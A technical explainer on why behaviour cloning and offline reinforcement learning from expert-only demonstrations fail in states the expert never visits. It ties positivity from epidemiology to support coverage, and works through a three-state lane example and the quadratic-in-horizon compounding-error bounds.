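# Why learning from expert-only data fails outside the states the expert visits

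## Demonstrations, support and the positivity assumption

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods that build a decision rule from recordings of an expert, who can be a human driver, a doctor or another computer program. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards for desirable actions and penalties for undesirable ones. With demonstrations, the system learns from the difference between its behaviour and the expert's. The approach appeals most where trial and error is dangerous, as in medicine.

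A recording of an expert contains only the situations the expert encountered and the choices the expert made in them. Epidemiologists have the same problem with missing data when they estimate a treatment's effect from hospital records, because doctors never give some treatments to certain kinds of patients. *Positivity* is the assumption that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, and epidemiologists have studied its failures for years.

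### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes the situation at the moment of a decision, such as a car's position in its lane or the contents of a patient's chart. An *action* is one of the options available at that moment. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps in one run of a task. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, with its states, actions and rewards in order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms for "trajectory".

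Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, which *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines as a process in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any history that affects what happens next. A blood test alone is not enough to describe a patient's state if the effect of the next drug depends on the previous one. For that reason, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) describes a patient by current measurements, the most recent treatment and its result, and a few simple summaries of earlier history.

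Running a policy produces some states often, some rarely and some never. The *visitation distribution* records these frequencies. If $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, then the average over a whole run is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d_t^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Summing the state-action frequencies over actions gives the frequency of each state. The *support* of a policy is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, whose frequency is above zero. The frequencies and the support depend on the environment as well as the policy. For example, a car following the same steering rule visits different parts of the road in dry weather and on ice.

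*Expert-only data* are trajectories recorded while the expert alone was acting, with no other behaviour mixed in. Three families of methods use such data.

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to imitate an expert, without rewards, through ordinary supervised learning on pairs of states and expert actions. The state is the input and the action is the label.

*Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, without further interaction with the environment. The learned policy is meant to earn as much total reward as possible and may differ from the policy that produced the data.

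*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the expert's trajectories, without any rewards, and infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair.

### Positivity in medicine

Doctors can treat some strokes with thrombolysis, a drug that dissolves the clot. Under current guidelines, patients who present more than 24 hours after the stroke are generally not eligible for it (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*). Suppose a researcher wants to use a registry of past patients to learn how these late arrivals would have fared with the drug. The registry may list thousands of them, but none received the drug.

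The trouble shows up in the formula that researchers use. Let $Z$ stand for the recorded characteristics of a patient, $A$ for the treatment and $Y$ for the outcome. The average outcome if everybody received treatment $a$ is

$$E[Y^{a}] = \sum_{z} E[Y \mid A=a, Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z).$$

In words: take each type of patient, find the average outcome among those of that type who did receive $a$, and weight it by how common the type is. For late-arriving stroke patients the inner average runs over an empty group and has no value. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write the assumption that rules this out as

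$$\Pr(A=a \mid Z=z) \ge \epsilon > 0$$

for every treatment $a$ under comparison and every type $z$ that occurs in the population. The probability on the left is the *propensity*. Nothing here demands balance. A treatment that one patient in fifty receives satisfies the condition as well as a treatment that half of them receive, provided $\epsilon$ is small enough. Randomised trials satisfy it by design, since the experimenter fixes the propensity in advance.

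Patients usually face a sequence of treatment decisions. For this case, Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, state positivity in terms of histories, where a history $h$ is everything measured and every treatment given before the current decision. If $h$ has a positive probability in the data, then every admissible next treatment must have a positive probability given $h$. The condition does not need to cover histories with zero probability, because if every admissible treatment is possible at the first decision and at each history that follows, no sequence of admissible treatments can lead to such a history.

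### From patient histories to states

These ideas translate almost directly into the language of policies. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates a policy with a physician who adapts each treatment to the patient's changing condition. According to Rawat, when the state is the recorded history, the probability that the data-collecting policy takes an action is the same as the propensity. Matsson and colleagues observe that estimating how likely clinicians are to choose each treatment in each state is called propensity estimation in one literature and behaviour cloning in another.

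| Causal inference | Sequential decisions | Stroke example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history | State | Time since stroke, age, scans, earlier treatment |
| Treatment | Action | Thrombolysis or no thrombolysis |
| The doctor's habit, measured by the propensity | The expert's policy | Thrombolysis only within 24 hours |
| Treatment regime under study | Proposed policy | Thrombolysis for everyone |
| Positivity | Coverage of the proposed policy's support | Some late arrivals receive the drug |

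The last row needs a qualification, which Rawat supplies: coverage and positivity correspond only once someone has fixed both the proposed policy and the description of the state. Wang and Tom's version asks for every admissible treatment at every history, which suits a search over all possible regimes. To evaluate one particular regime, less will do. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the weaker condition: a treatment must be possible in the data only where the regime could call for it. Reinforcement learning has the same idea in terms of visitation. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) the data-collecting policy $\beta$ covers the optimal policy $\pi^*$ if, at every step $t$,

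$$d_t^{\pi^*}(s,a) > 0 \;\text{ implies }\; d_t^{\beta}(s,a) > 0.$$

The same test applies if any other policy replaces $\pi^*$. "Overlap" is a looser term for how much the two policies share states and actions.

The method of Matsson and colleagues assumes that medical records come from many practitioners, who do not all treat similar patients alike. This variation gives several treatments a propensity above zero in the same state. By contrast, an expert demonstrator who always makes the same choice in a given state has a propensity of one for that choice and zero for every other. Data from such an expert violate the full version of positivity in every visited state that offers more than one action, but they satisfy the weaker version for at least one policy, the expert's own.

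Positivity is one of three assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from records like these. *Consistency* means that the outcome observed under an action is the one that action would produce if someone chose it deliberately. *Exchangeability* means that the recorded history captures every common cause of the choice and the outcome. It fails if, for example, doctors give a drug to patients who look robust and nobody records how they looked. Rawat warns that knowing the propensities exactly does not establish exchangeability, and that more varied data do not remove bias from unrecorded common causes. Only positivity can be checked directly against the data, as *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* points out. Yet *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity.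 It also found that studies using reinforcement learning were less likely to mention the causal assumptions than those using g-methods, a group of techniques from epidemiology for treatments that vary over time.

### Structural and practical violations

Positivity can fail in two ways. In a *structural violation*, the action or state has probability zero in the data source. In a *practical violation*, the action or state is possible but too rare to appear often enough in a finite sample. Zivich and colleagues call these deterministic and stochastic violations, and link the first to identification and the second to estimation. With a structural violation, the quantity of interest is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data from the same source would not determine its value. With a practical violation, enough data from the source would determine the value, but it is hard to estimate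 from the sample at hand.

The late stroke patients are a structural case. For a practical one, Churilov and colleagues imagine a study in which no one aged 70 to 73 happened to have a thrombectomy (mechanical clot removal), although younger and older patients did. No rule excluded patients of that age, and a larger registry would probably include some. Structural violations can also depend on what happens to a patient over time. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) considers a regime that adds anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) to opioids. Heart failure rules out NSAIDs, so if no patient with heart failure ever receives them, anyone with heart failure who takes opioids can no longer follow the regime.

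The two kinds can look identical in the data. Zivich and colleagues tabulate a sample of 246 people by two yes-or-no characteristics. All 15 people who have neither characteristic took the action under study, so the cell for those who did not take it is empty. The table is equally consistent with a population in which such people cannot avoid the action and one in which each of them has a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it. The paper attributes the gap in the second population to bad luck, but a gap is the likely result there, since the chance that all 15 people take the action is $0.99^{15}$, or about 86 per cent. The sample would need 69 such people before an exception became more likely than not. Determining which population the sample came from requires background knowledge about how the data arose.

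The distinction between the two kinds is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Doctors do sometimes give penicillin to an allergic patient by mistake, so its propensity is not quite zero, but Zivich and colleagues still call the violation structural. The $\epsilon$ in their condition allows for such cases, and the analyst must judge how small a probability to treat as zero. Larger samples also cannot close every practical gap when the state includes a continuous quantity, such as age to the day or a car's distance from the kerb. Hardly any two records share such a state exactly, so at any sample size the analyst has to assume that nearby states behave alike.

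"Structural" also covers two different situations. Zivich and colleagues mention the effect of pregnancy on heart disease across the whole population, a question that makes no sense for the many people who could not become pregnant. In contrast, a doctor could give thrombolysis at 30 hours and it would have some result, but the registry has no such cases because the guidelines forbid it. Expert demonstrations are nearly always like the second case, since the driver could have steered towards the verge but did not.

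### The lane example

A small driving task has all of these features. There are three states, Centre, Edge and Ditch, and two actions, A and B. Each step that begins in Centre earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. In Centre, action A keeps the car in place and action B moves it to Edge. The effects of the actions at Edge depend on which of two worlds the car is in.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state in world 1 | Next state in world 2 |
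|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | A | 1 | Centre | Centre |
| Centre | B | 1 | Edge | Edge |
| Edge | A | 0 | Centre | Ditch |
| Edge | B | 0 | Ditch | Centre |
| Ditch | A or B | 0 | Ditch | Ditch |

In world 1, A at Edge brings the car back and B puts it in the ditch permanently. In world 2, the effects of A and B at Edge are swapped. The expert starts in Centre and always plays A there. With a horizon of $H = 5$, the trajectory is Centre, A, reward 1, repeated five times, for a total reward of 5. This trajectory has probability one in both worlds, so they yield identical data and no analysis of the recordings alone can tell them apart.

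The expert only ever takes action A at Centre, so $d(\text{Centre}, \text{A}) = 1$ and the other five state-action pairs have probability zero. One of these, Centre with B, is an untried action in a familiar state, like thrombolysis for a late arrival. The other four belong to Edge and Ditch, where the propensity is undefined because the data contain no visits to those states. An expert who knew the road would choose A at Edge in world 1 and B at Edge in world 2, but it never reaches Edge. Wang and Tom's condition fails only at Centre, where B has probability zero, and the other states are never reached as a result.

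A policy stays inside the expert's support as long as it always plays A in Centre, and playing B even once takes it outside. A cloned policy that copies the expert imperfectly also leaves the support if it slips to Edge by accident. Such a slip is the starting point of what the imitation-learning literature calls compounding error.

The violation is structural, since a million further steps would only add a million copies of the same row. It would be practical instead if the driver's hand slipped to B, on average, once in a thousand steps in Centre. A recording of 1,000 steps would then still contain no visit to Edge with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent, but a longer recording would eventually include one. Unlike some real data, the example has a state that describes the situation completely and no hidden cause linking the expert's choices to the rewards, so consistency and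 exchangeability hold, and positivity is the only assumption that fails.

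## What expert data leave undetermined

In the lane example, the expert's recordings are the same whether action A at Edge saves the car or wrecks it. Recordings of one policy can similarly lack the facts needed to predict how another policy will perform. Writing the prediction as a formula shows which facts the recordings must contain.

### The value of a policy

The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns in an average run. Let $\tau$ stand for a sequence of states and actions $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H$, and let $r(s,a)$ be the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

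$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\;p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

A policy's expected total reward is a sum over all possible sequences of states and actions, with each sequence's total reward weighted by its probability. That probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Statisticians call this sum the *g-formula*. Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, credit it to the epidemiologist James Robins and sort its factors by where they come from. Whoever proposes a policy knows its action probabilities, but the transition probabilities and the rewards have to come from data.

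The obvious estimate of a transition probability is the fraction of times that $s'$ followed when the expert took action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert never took $a$ in $s$, this fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. The average reward for that pair is undefined for the same reason.

With $H = 5$, a policy for the lane that plays B in Centre and A at Edge earns 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 in world 1, a total of 3. In world 2 it earns 1 on the first step, reaches Edge and ends up in the ditch, for a total of 1. A researcher who has only the expert's recordings cannot compute either total, because the first step requires the reward and next state for B in Centre. Even with that row of the table, the researcher would still need the row for A at Edge. Computing the value of the expert's policy requires only the row for A in Centre, which the recordings contain, so its value of 5 is identifiable.

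*Sequential positivity*, which applies the coverage condition to whole histories, prevents these gaps. von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings*, use it to evaluate automated systems that decide which medical tests to order. Let $h_t$ be the history before decision $t$, $\pi$ the proposed policy and $\beta$ the policy that collected the data. For some constant $c > 0$ and every step, history and action,

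$$p_{\pi}(h_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t) > 0 \;\text{ implies }\; p_{\beta}(h_t)\,\beta(a_t\mid h_t) \ge c.$$

The product on the right can be zero because the history never occurs in the data or because the action never follows it. For the policy that plays B in Centre, the product is zero at the first step because the expert's probability of B is zero, and at every later step because no recorded history includes Edge. The lane is a Markov process with fixed rules, so a recording of A at Edge from any step of any run would supply the missing transition.

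Positivity is harder to satisfy when actions are continuous. If an expert's steering angle varies smoothly, the probability that it is exactly 3 degrees is zero, so a policy that always steers at exactly 3 degrees violates positivity. Dawid and Constantinou note that assuming the outcome changes continuously with the action can help. Smoothness assumptions of this kind also yield bounds.

Changing the estimator does not solve the problem. Inverse probability weighting, a common method, multiplies each recorded run's reward by the run's probability under the proposed policy divided by its probability under the expert. In the lane, the only recorded run has probability zero under the policy that plays B in Centre. The estimate is therefore 0 in both worlds, although the true values are 3 and 1, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is wrong. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) describes the bias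 for single decisions. With weighting alone, the bias depends on how much probability the proposed policy gives to actions that the data-collecting policy never takes. "Doubly robust" methods add a fitted model of the rewards, and their bias depends on that model's errors for the same actions, for which there are no data to check the model.

### Dawid and Constantinou's counterexample

A perfect fit to the data is not always enough, even when the world works the same way under both policies. Dawid and Constantinou give a two-stage example. A measurement $L_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A treatment $A$ is 0 (no treatment) or 1 (treatment), and the later measurement is $L_2 = L_1 + A$. This rule holds however people choose the treatment, and there is no hidden cause. Nobody receives the treatment in the observed regime, but everybody does in the proposed one.

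| | Prediction when $A=0$ | Prediction when $A=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True rule, $L_1 + A$ | $L_1$ | $L_1 + 1$ |
| $W_o$ | $L_1$ | 0 |
| $W_s$ | 2 | $L_1 + 1$ |

The function $W_o$ matches $L_2$ with probability one in the observed regime, so it is as correct a conditional expectation of $L_2$ there as the true rule. Yet for treated people it predicts 0, when their true average is 1.5. Conversely, the function $W_s$ is perfect when everybody receives the treatment and wrong when nobody does.

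By definition, a conditional expectation can take any value where the conditioning event has probability zero. A method proven to find a conditional expectation, given enough data, could therefore return $W_o$ and still meet its guarantee. Positivity, the condition that every event possible in the proposed regime is also possible in the observed one, removes this freedom. If the world also works the same way in both regimes, a function that is correct with probability one in the observed regime is correct with probability one in the proposed regime.

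### Why no algorithm can separate the two worlds

Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of a dataset of $n$ expert runs in worlds 1 and 2. The expert produces the same trajectory with probability one in both worlds, so $P_1 = P_2$ for every $n$. Suppose an algorithm, possibly randomized, guesses the world from the dataset. It answers "world 1" with the same probability $q$ in both worlds because its input has the same distribution. The guess is right with probability $q$ in world 1 and $1-q$ in world 2. These probabilities sum to one, so no algorithm can guess correctly with probability greater than one half in both worlds.

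The argument also covers algorithms that output a policy. Let $q$ be the probability that the learned policy plays A at Edge. Suppose the policy always plays A in Centre, and the car starts at Edge with five steps left. The right action earns 0 on the first step and 4 over the rest, while the wrong action earns 0 in total. The expected total is $4q$ in world 1 and $4(1-q)$ in world 2, so the smaller of the two is at most 2. An expert who knew the road would earn 4 in either world.

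Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a version for noisy measurements. Suppose that two processes differ by $\varepsilon$ (as a root mean square) within the range of the training data, that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that there are $n$ measurements. For at least one of the processes, any test identifies it correctly with probability no greater than

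$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, this limit is about 69 per cent for 10,000 measurements and almost 100 per cent for a million. If the processes agree exactly within the range, it is 50 per cent at every sample size, however much they differ outside.

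These proofs assume that both possibilities are open. Someone who knows that A steers right and that the ditch is on the left can rule out world 2 without any recordings. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, and the recordings cannot confirm it.

### Deterministic experts

Expert data leave the most undetermined when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If there are ten possible actions, the data contain no examples of the other nine in any state the expert visits, however long the recording. Without further assumptions, the data determine the values of policies that agree with the expert in every state the expert visits, and generally no others.

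Fixed rules often remove the variation that would fill these gaps. Tamano's examples include clinical guidelines and advertising systems that never show some advertisements outside set criteria.

### Estimation error, confounding and causal confusion

Learned policies also fail for reasons other than missing support. One is estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Quadrupling the number of independent measurements halves the typical error of their average. Another is confounding, which does not shrink with more data and can mislead the learner even in states that the expert visits every day. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) considers an expert who responds to context that the learner cannot see. For example, a driver might slow down on hearing a siren when the recordings contain only video. The frequency of braking in each recorded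 scene then does not reveal how the driver would respond if someone staged that scene without a siren.

*Causal confusion* occurs when a cloned policy responds to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to what caused the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, while the same network with the dashboard masked learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

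Ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose the expert brakes once in every 1,000 frames of video, for 50 frames. A policy that copies the brake light is wrong on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first frame after release, when it is still on. The policy therefore matches the expert on 99.8 per cent of frames. But when it drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

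De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the policies with this extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but earned lower rewards. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a simulated city, where a policy given a history of the car's positions fitted the held-out data better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). The policy with the history drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

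Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. In these experiments the learner can observe the previous states and actions, so they are not hidden common causes. They blame limited data, restricted models and feedback, since one mistaken braking becomes an input to the next decision. They argue that cloning would find the right policy if the data were unlimited and represented every situation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) agrees that such settings contain no explicit hidden confounder, although one can model the misleading correlation as if there were one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data would not help. It regards the whole family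 of failures as unsolved, whichever name is used.

Each account fits part of the brake-light example. The recordings include the frames in which the expert starts to brake, and these contradict the shortcut. A learner that gave those frames more weight could reject the shortcut using only states the expert visits. But a policy that brakes by mistake can leave the car standing still on an empty road. The recordings may not include that state, and there the problem is one of support.

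### What fitted models do outside the data

A neural network returns an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. When the data don't determine the output, it depends on the network's design, how it was trained and the format of its inputs.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks made of ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones through unchanged. Outside the training range, the networks' predictions soon became linear along any straight line from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved this for extremely wide two-layer networks, and in their experiments a straight line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in predictions outside the range. Such predictions are right if the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction, but wrong for most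 curves. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly explains that the network continues its outermost piece indefinitely, as a slope or a flat line, because there are no data beyond the boundary to add a bend.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency in networks that process images and text. Across eight datasets, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the overall frequency of each label. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominated the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a network.

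The expert always plays A in the lane, so A is the best constant guess there. A cloned network with this tendency would also play A at Edge, which rescues the car in world 1 and puts it in the ditch in world 2. The network and its training data would be identical in both worlds.

Designers can influence these tendencies. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, can produce arbitrarily large outputs far from the data. Adding a single such step keeps the average output over random initialisations bounded. This guarantee depends on the training process, because other settings of a network with layer normalisation can fit the same data equally well and still give arbitrarily large outputs. A bounded output can also be wrong, so limiting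 the size of a car's steering commands prevents some accidents but does not stop the car from turning the wrong way.

The format of the input can matter as much. Aguilar and colleagues gave TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, points from one cycle of a sine wave and had it predict the next cycle. Its error was 226.2 per cent when the input was the raw number $x$, and 0.1 per cent when the inputs were $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The model's weights were the same both times, and its error within the training range was only 0.2 per cent with the first format and 0.1 per cent with the second. The second format in effect builds in the fact that the curve repeats.

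*Into the danger zone* (2026) points to a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks stay accurate much further from their data than pessimistic theory implies. They succeed when their inductive biases suit the problem, whether by chance or because a designer chose them well. Low error on held-out expert data is not evidence that the biases suit the problem.

### The perfect imitator

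A perfect imitator would need none of the missing information. Suppose a policy starts where the expert started, faces the same environment and takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits. Its first state is one the expert visits, and taking the expert's action there leads to another such state. The same holds at every step up to $H$. The policy therefore never reaches Edge, so its choice there would not affect its reward.

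This reply has good support. Spencer and colleagues define an "easy" regime, in which the learner's class of possible policies includes the expert's. They found that common imitation benchmarks belong to this regime and that plain behaviour cloning performed very well on them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with a logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert within the learner's policy class, it proves a guarantee whose data requirement does not depend on the horizon.

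The reply is correct, but it applies to a policy that never needs the missing facts, and the data still do not contain them. It also depends on conditions that recordings cannot guarantee. In what Spencer and colleagues call the "hard" regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy exactly and the expert does not visit every state. The ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's at a given state can then be infinite, as it is at Edge for any learner that goes there.

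### Four routes off the support

The learner's own errors are one way it reaches states the expert never visited. Santana notes that a finite set of demonstrations may not cover every variation in a task, so the learner copies the expert inexactly. In the lane, choosing B once in Centre is enough to reach Edge, where further mistakes may be more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs. Success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy meets.

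A disturbance or a new starting state can also put the learner in a state the expert data don't cover, even if the learner makes no error. A gust of wind may push the car from Centre to Edge, or the run may begin at Edge. A learner that copies the expert perfectly still has no recorded action to follow there.

Optimisation can also move a policy away from the expert's behaviour. To outperform the expert, a designer has to compare the expert's actions with others, including some the expert never tried. If a fitted model overestimates the value of B in Centre, optimisation will make the policy choose B every time, which takes the car to Edge. A reward function inferred from the demonstrations does not solve this, because its values for untried actions are also untested.

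Finally, the environment may change. On an icy road, A in Centre might sometimes slide the car to Edge, even under the expert's own policy. The recorded data would then be wrong as well as incomplete, because the transition probabilities for A in Centre came from a dry road. The g-formula would still have an estimate for every factor it needs to evaluate the expert's policy, and it would still give a value of 5. Checking that the policy chooses only actions the expert took would not reveal the mistake.

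## How small imitation errors take a policy off the expert's states

When a cloned policy drives a car, a wrong steering command changes the situation the car is in next. The policy's error rate on the expert's states can therefore be a poor guide to how well it drives. By contrast, an image classifier that mislabels 1 per cent of photographs will go on mislabelling about 1 per cent of them, because a wrong label does not change the next photograph.

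### Ross and Bagnell's bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. Then

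$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon H^2,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy.

To see why, imagine that the learner and the expert drive identical cars from the same starting point and meet the same gusts of wind. As long as they choose the same actions, the two cars stay in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner, placed in the expert's state at step $t$, would choose a different action. The cars can part for the first time at step $t$ only if this happens, so the probability that they have parted by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. Until they part, their costs are equal. From then on, the learner can pay at most 1 more than the expert at each step. Adding up the steps gives

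$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\varepsilon_k \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{H}(H-k+1)\,\varepsilon_k \;\le\; H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\varepsilon_k \;=\; \varepsilon H^2.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. The original proof makes the same argument using state distributions. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) recounts how the proof separates the states the learner reaches without a mistake from those it reaches after at least one.

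If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the sum is about half of $\varepsilon H^2$. It reaches the full amount only if the mistakes come at the start of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from the earlier paper in which the total cost is $(1-\varepsilon H)J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon H^2$. A policy would have this cost if it erred on the first step with probability $\varepsilon H$, incurred the maximum cost on every step of those runs, and matched the expert in all others.

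The factor of $H^2$ also depends on how the task assigns loss. If a run is scored only as a success or a failure, a mistake can add at most 1 to the total loss, however early it occurs. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* adapts the proof to such tasks and obtains a bound of order $\varepsilon H$.

### One slip in a hundred

In the lane example, let $H = 100$ and suppose the learner plays B by mistake on 1 per cent of its steps in Centre and plays A everywhere else. The expert visits only Centre, so the learner's error rate on the expert's states is 1 per cent in both worlds.

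In world 1, playing A at Edge brings the car back, so a slip costs one step. If $c_t$ is the probability that the car is in Centre at step $t$, then $c_1 = 1$ and

$$c_{t+1} = 0.99\,c_t + (1-c_t).$$

Over 100 steps these probabilities add up to 99.0, the expected number of steps in Centre. In world 2, playing A at Edge puts the car in the ditch, so it is in Centre only if it has never slipped. The expected number of steps there is

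$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,t-1} = \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{0.01} \approx 63.4.$$

The expert earns 100 in either world. The table gives the learner's expected loss relative to the expert for two slip rates and two horizons.

| Slip rate | Horizon | Loss in world 1 | Loss in world 2 | $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 36.6 | 100 |
| 1% | 200 | 2.0 | 113.4 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 10 |
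| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.6 | 40 |

Doubling the horizon doubles the loss in world 1. In world 2 it nearly quadruples the loss at the lower slip rate, as the bound suggests. At the higher rate it only triples the loss, because by then many cars are already in the ditch. At a slip rate of 1 per cent the bound is useless for either horizon, since no policy can lose more than $H$.

Ross and colleagues give a condition under which the loss grows only in proportion to $H$. Suppose the learner makes one wrong choice and the expert then takes over. If the loss from that choice is never more than $u$, the learner's total loss is at most $u\varepsilon H$. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. But $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits, which cannot be estimated from expert-only data. An expert who knew the road could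 return from Edge in one step in both worlds, but the learner never saw that correction. In the paper's own method, DAgger, the expert supplies the correct action in the states the learner reaches.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

The 1 per cent slip rate in this calculation is an assumption. A learner that memorised a single expert run would always play A in Centre and so never slip. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, make the same point about Ross and Bagnell's example, in which cloning is perfect after one demonstration. They ask how much a learner must lose when its only limitation is having seen just $N$ expert runs.

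Their setting has a finite number of states, $|S|$, and the right action may change from step to step. The cloned policy copies a deterministic expert wherever the recordings include the state at that step, and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability $p$. The state is missing from all $N$ recordings of that step with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the learner's error rate. This product is never more than $1/(eN)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. Common states are almost certain to be in the data, and very rare ones hardly matter. Adding up all the states gives an error rate of at most $|S|/(eN)$, and Ross and Bagnell's bound turns this into an extra cost of order

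$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

With 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the error rate is at most 0.37 per cent and the extra cost at most 37.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. To see why, suppose a car meets one of many bends at each step, most of them so rare that a given bend turns up at a given step about once in $N$ runs. The expert knows the one safe action for each bend, and any other action puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run. At each step of a new run, the chance of meeting a bend that the recordings lack is of order $|S|/N$, and the learner can only guess what to do there.

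The same limit applies if the learner drives during training and asks the expert what to do in every state it visits, over $N$ runs. The learner cannot ask about a bend that first appears after training, so DAgger and similar methods cannot beat plain cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with the linear bound of Ross and colleagues, because in that case one wrong action ruins all the remaining steps and $u$ is about as large as $H$.

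Knowing the transition probabilities does help the learner. If the expert is also deterministic, the method that Rajaraman and colleagues propose reduces the dependence on the horizon from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$ or better. The learner copies the expert's actions in some of the recorded states, and elsewhere chooses actions that bring its state frequencies close to the expert's. In the lane, a learner with the transition table could look up which action leads from Edge back to Centre, where the expert spends all its time.

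### Counting whole runs

Ross and Bagnell's $\varepsilon$ measures error per step. We can instead use the probability $q$ that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole expert run. If each step earns at most 1, the learner loses at most $H$ when they disagree and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is at most $qH$. $q$ can be as large as $\varepsilon H$, which gives the earlier bound of $\varepsilon H^2$, but it can also be much smaller.

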